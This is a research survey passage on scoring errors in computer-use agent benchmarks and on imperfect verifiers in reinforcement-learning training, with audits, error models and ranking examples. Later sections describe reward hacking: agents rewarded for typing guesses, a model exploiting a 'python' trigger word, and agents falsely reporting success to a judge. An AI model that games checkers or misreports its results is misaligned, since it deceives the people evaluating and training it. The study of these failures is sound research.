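Dong and colleagues did this in July 2026 for 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The benchmarks were OSWorld and four others that cover websites and business software. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed every run, including its screenshots, and labelled it as a real agent failure, a correct result that the checker had rejected, a broken task, or a case with insufficient evidence. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and a sample of 30 on which they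 had agreed.

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Sixteen (10.7%) were false negatives and seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks. Another five were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
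| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery data. The folder where Linux lists power supplies was empty. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs. In WebArena, an agent was marked as failing even though it correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. WorkArena, which checks particular fields in business records, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but a sample that small would show none about 5% of the time even if 12% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong.

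The graders often disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, individual graders considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two graders, was only 0.36. This set included every run on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher. Without screenshots, the two models found fewer false negatives, 8 and 6 instead of 14 and 10.

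The audit included no runs scored as successes, so it doesn't measure false positives. Dong and colleagues also didn't choose the benchmarks for having generated files. The 15.3% is therefore evidence that wrong verdicts are common in established benchmarks, but not an estimate of their rate in generated tasks.

### Faults in generated tasks

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about generated tasks. To study why agents fail, the system has a model build variations on 14 tasks from existing benchmarks. The agents mostly work through code and typed commands.

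The system accepts a task only if the reference solution passes, doing nothing fails, and a separate model finds no serious fault in the instruction or checker. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the first two tests rejected 349 candidates. The reviewing model then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102, most often because an agent could get credit through a shortcut. Testing only a correct result and an untouched machine therefore misses many faults. These figures count rounds, and one task can go through several, so they aren't comparable with the 12% of tasks that CUA-Gym's later filters removed.

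The researchers then examined a random sample of 20 accepted tasks by hand. One had a wrong expected value, and five others had an ambiguous output format where, for example, the checker required exact spacing that the instruction didn't mention. The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 1% to 24% for wrong values and 15% to 52% for either fault.

A flawed task doesn't distort the result of every run, however. An agent that happens to use the expected spacing will pass, and one that gets the numbers wrong should fail anyway. When Huang and colleagues classified 940 failures, they attributed only 1.9% to formatting and 3.1% to the software running the agent. They also reran the reference solutions for nine tasks that every tested agent had failed, and all nine passed, so those tasks were probably hard rather than impossible.

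### Searching for faults with a model

In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, tested a cheaper way to find such problems. Their auditor, based on Claude Opus 4.7, reads a task's instruction, files, checker and stored answer. It looks for three kinds of fault:

- The instruction is ambiguous or leaves out something that the agent needs to know.
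- The environment conflicts with the instruction. For example, the instruction tells the agent to inspect a project's history with the program git, but git isn't installed.
- The evaluation is too strict, too lax or aimed at the wrong thing, or the stored answer is wrong.

The second category covers OSWorld's battery task and an invoice workbook without a payment status column. The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported that 25.7% of the tasks had at least one major fault.

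Reviewers checked 56 major findings by the auditor, from 12 benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. A separate test measured how many faults the auditor missed by comparing its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had made independently. In this test, the auditor used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and could also read agents' runs. It found 14 of the 21 faults, or 17 counting partial matches.

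An auditor that misses up to a third of the faults and raises some false alarms shouldn't delete tasks by itself, but it can help people decide where to look. For OSWorld-Verified, it costs about $0.80 per task on average, or around $300 for the whole benchmark.

### OSWorld after its repairs

Epoch AI's review of OSWorld gives examples of flaws that remained after the large update of July 2025. Some checkers were too strict. One task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires the time to be noon on both days. Others were too lax. In one task, a user with a spreadsheet at 260% zoom asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit", and the checker accepts any lower level, even an unreadable 10%.

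OSWorld's maintainers kept making corrections, and by the time of the review they had changed about another 10% of the instructions. But the May 2026 audit still reported major faults in 60 of 369 tasks and minor ones in 75. If reviewers confirmed 73% of the major reports, as they did in the mixed sample, about 44 tasks (12%) would have a major fault. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a tenth, but the two reviews used different standards, so comparing them doesn't show whether the benchmark improved. Two months after the audit, Dong and colleagues found the impossible battery task in runs from OSWorld-Verified.

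Repairs also make old and new scores harder to compare. An agent's score can rise because someone fixed a task it had been unable to complete. Scores can also change without any edits, because about 10% of the tasks use live websites.

### From true ability to reported score

Suppose an agent would complete a share *p* of the tasks correctly if none were broken. Let *b* be the share of broken tasks, which every agent fails, *n* the share of correct results that checkers reject, and *f* the share of wrong results that they accept. If these errors affect all agents equally, the expected score is

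*S* = (1 − *b*) × [*p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If 5% of tasks are broken, checkers reject 10% of correct results and there are no false positives, this becomes

*S* = 0.95 × 0.90 × *p* = 0.855*p*

| True ability | Reported score | Share of failure verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.8% | 17% |
| 80% | 68.4% | 40% |
| 90% | 77.0% | 59% |
| 100% | 85.5% | 100% |

No agent can be expected to score above 85.5%. The order of the agents stays the same, but the gap between the second and third shrinks from 10 points to 8.6, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. If every run on the 369 tasks is independent, the true gap is 3.8 standard errors and the reported gap is 2.6. A benchmark with these faults would need more than twice as many tasks to separate the two agents as clearly as one without them.

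False positives raise scores and shrink the gap further. If the checkers also accept 5% of wrong results, the same two agents score 77.4% and 69.4%, 8.1 points apart. Repairing broken tasks also raises scores, but it widens the gap. If the builders fixed all the broken tasks in the original example, the agent with a true ability of 90% would go from 77.0% to 81.0% without having improved.

The audit by Dong and colleagues gives wrong verdicts as a share of failures, so it has to be converted before anyone applies it to a score. An agent that scores 60% fails 40% of its runs. If 15.3% of those verdicts are wrong, they make up

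0.40 × 0.153 ≈ 6.1%

of all runs. The confidence interval gives a range of 4.2% to 8.8%. The agent's score wouldn't rise by exactly 6.1 points, because only the false negatives become successes, while the broken tasks drop out of the total. The corrected score would be about 65.5%, assuming that none of the agent's successes are false positives.

The 15.3% figure may not apply to newer agents. As the table shows, the share of recorded failures that are scoring errors rises with ability, because a strong agent has few genuine failures left while the faulty tasks remain.

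The example's error rates may be too high for some benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, close to the example's ceiling of 85.5%. If the example's error rates applied there, the model's true ability would be nearly 98%. That is possible, but OSWorld-Verified may instead reject fewer correct results than the example assumes, or its checkers may accept some wrong ones.

### How errors can reverse a ranking

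Errors that affect all agents equally can't change their expected ranking unless *n* and *f* add up to 100% or more. But many errors affect agents differently depending on how they work. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which ask for a calculated value in a spreadsheet and have checkers that reject formulas. Agent A always enters a formula, and agent B always types the result.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
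|---|---|---|
| Correct results on the 20 spreadsheet tasks | 18 | 16 |
| Correct results on the other 80 tasks | 72 | 64 |
| Correct results that the checkers reject | 18 | 0 |
| Reported score | 72% | 80% |

A is better on both groups of tasks but finishes eight points behind. The checkers reject 18 of the 170 correct results, or 10.6%, about the same average rate as in the previous example. A benchmark's average error rate therefore doesn't show whether its ranking is right. In this case, B overtakes A once the checkers reject more than 11.1% of A's correct results and none of B's.

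Real rankings can also depend on which tasks are counted. Wang and colleagues recalculated the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard without the tasks in which their auditor had reported major or minor faults. The agent ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from fifth to twelfth, although its score rose from 78.4% to 85.9%. Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 moved from eleventh to fourth, and its score rose from 74.7% to 88.4%.

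When the researchers removed only the tasks with major faults, the two agents were almost tied, at 83.2% and 83.3%. Some of the removed tasks may have been sound but unusually hard, so the new order isn't necessarily correct. The same agent ranked first in both versions.

### Wrong rewards in training

In training, a false positive rewards whatever the agent did. Suppose a checker accepts any number in H1, and an agent makes eight attempts at the invoice task. It works carefully in four of them, of which three give the correct $5,500 and one runs out of steps. In the other four, it types a guess.

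Every attempt that leaves a number in H1 scores 1, and the unfinished attempt scores 0. The group comparison described in the first section converts these scores to +0.38 and −2.65. The unfinished attempt was one of the careful ones, so the careful attempts average −0.38, while the guesses average +0.38. Training therefore makes guessing more likely, even though every guess was wrong.

The main effect of a false negative is that the agent loses a useful example. But if the checker consistently rejects one kind of correct answer, the agent can also learn to avoid it. If correct formulas always fail, for example, the agent will learn to type totals instead. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

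*ZeroGUI* (2025) compared the two kinds of error in computer use. The researchers trained a small agent on generated tasks, used a model judge to provide the rewards, and tested the agent on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and the media player VLC. Precision is the share of accepted runs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct runs that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Agent's success after training |
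|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all screenshots and the agent's own statements | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Sees all screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Sees all screenshots and accepts a run only if four votes agree | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent's statements misled the judge, because an agent may report success when it has failed. The strictest judge rejected almost half of the correct runs but produced the best agent. This supports the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives, though the differences are small and the agent was weak by 2026 standards.

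The reward correction in a newer study, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, relies on error rates that the researchers estimated on separate tasks:

corrected reward = (judge's verdict − *f*) / (1 − *n* − *f*)

If the judge accepts 10% of wrong results and rejects 20% of correct ones, correcting for these errors means a pass counts as 1.29 instead of 1, and a failure as −0.14 instead of 0. The table gives success rates for agents trained separately for each operating system.

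| Benchmark | Before training | Judge's verdicts as rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |

Even uncorrected rewards improved the agents, so a judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. The correction helped further, but it can't identify which passes were wrong, because it gives every pass the same value. Some of the benefit may come from the correction increasing the difference between rewards for success and failure, which can affect this training method. The correction wouldn't help in CUA-Gym's method if it were applied before rewards are compared within each group, because the comparison would cancel it.

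Studies of code generation are more mixed on which error is worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the rewards. When false negatives stayed at 5%, raising false positives from 5% to 50% lowered the best average test reward only from 0.892 to 0.878. Raising false negatives by the same amount, with false positives at 5%, gave 0.896. The researchers say their results don't show that either error is generally worse than the other.

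*Rate or Fate?* (2026) found a larger difference when it held the sum of the two error rates fixed. According to Gupta and Joshi, models scored 14.6 when false positives were more common and 16.0 when false negatives were, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Random errors do less harm than recurring ones, though. In an arithmetic experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. A recurring error may also do little harm if the model can't find a way to trigger it. In one study of programming tasks, weak tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

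Gupta and Joshi write that there are no training studies of agentic verification yet. The two studies of computer-use agents above are partial exceptions, but they examined errors by model judges, not wrong answers stored with generated files.
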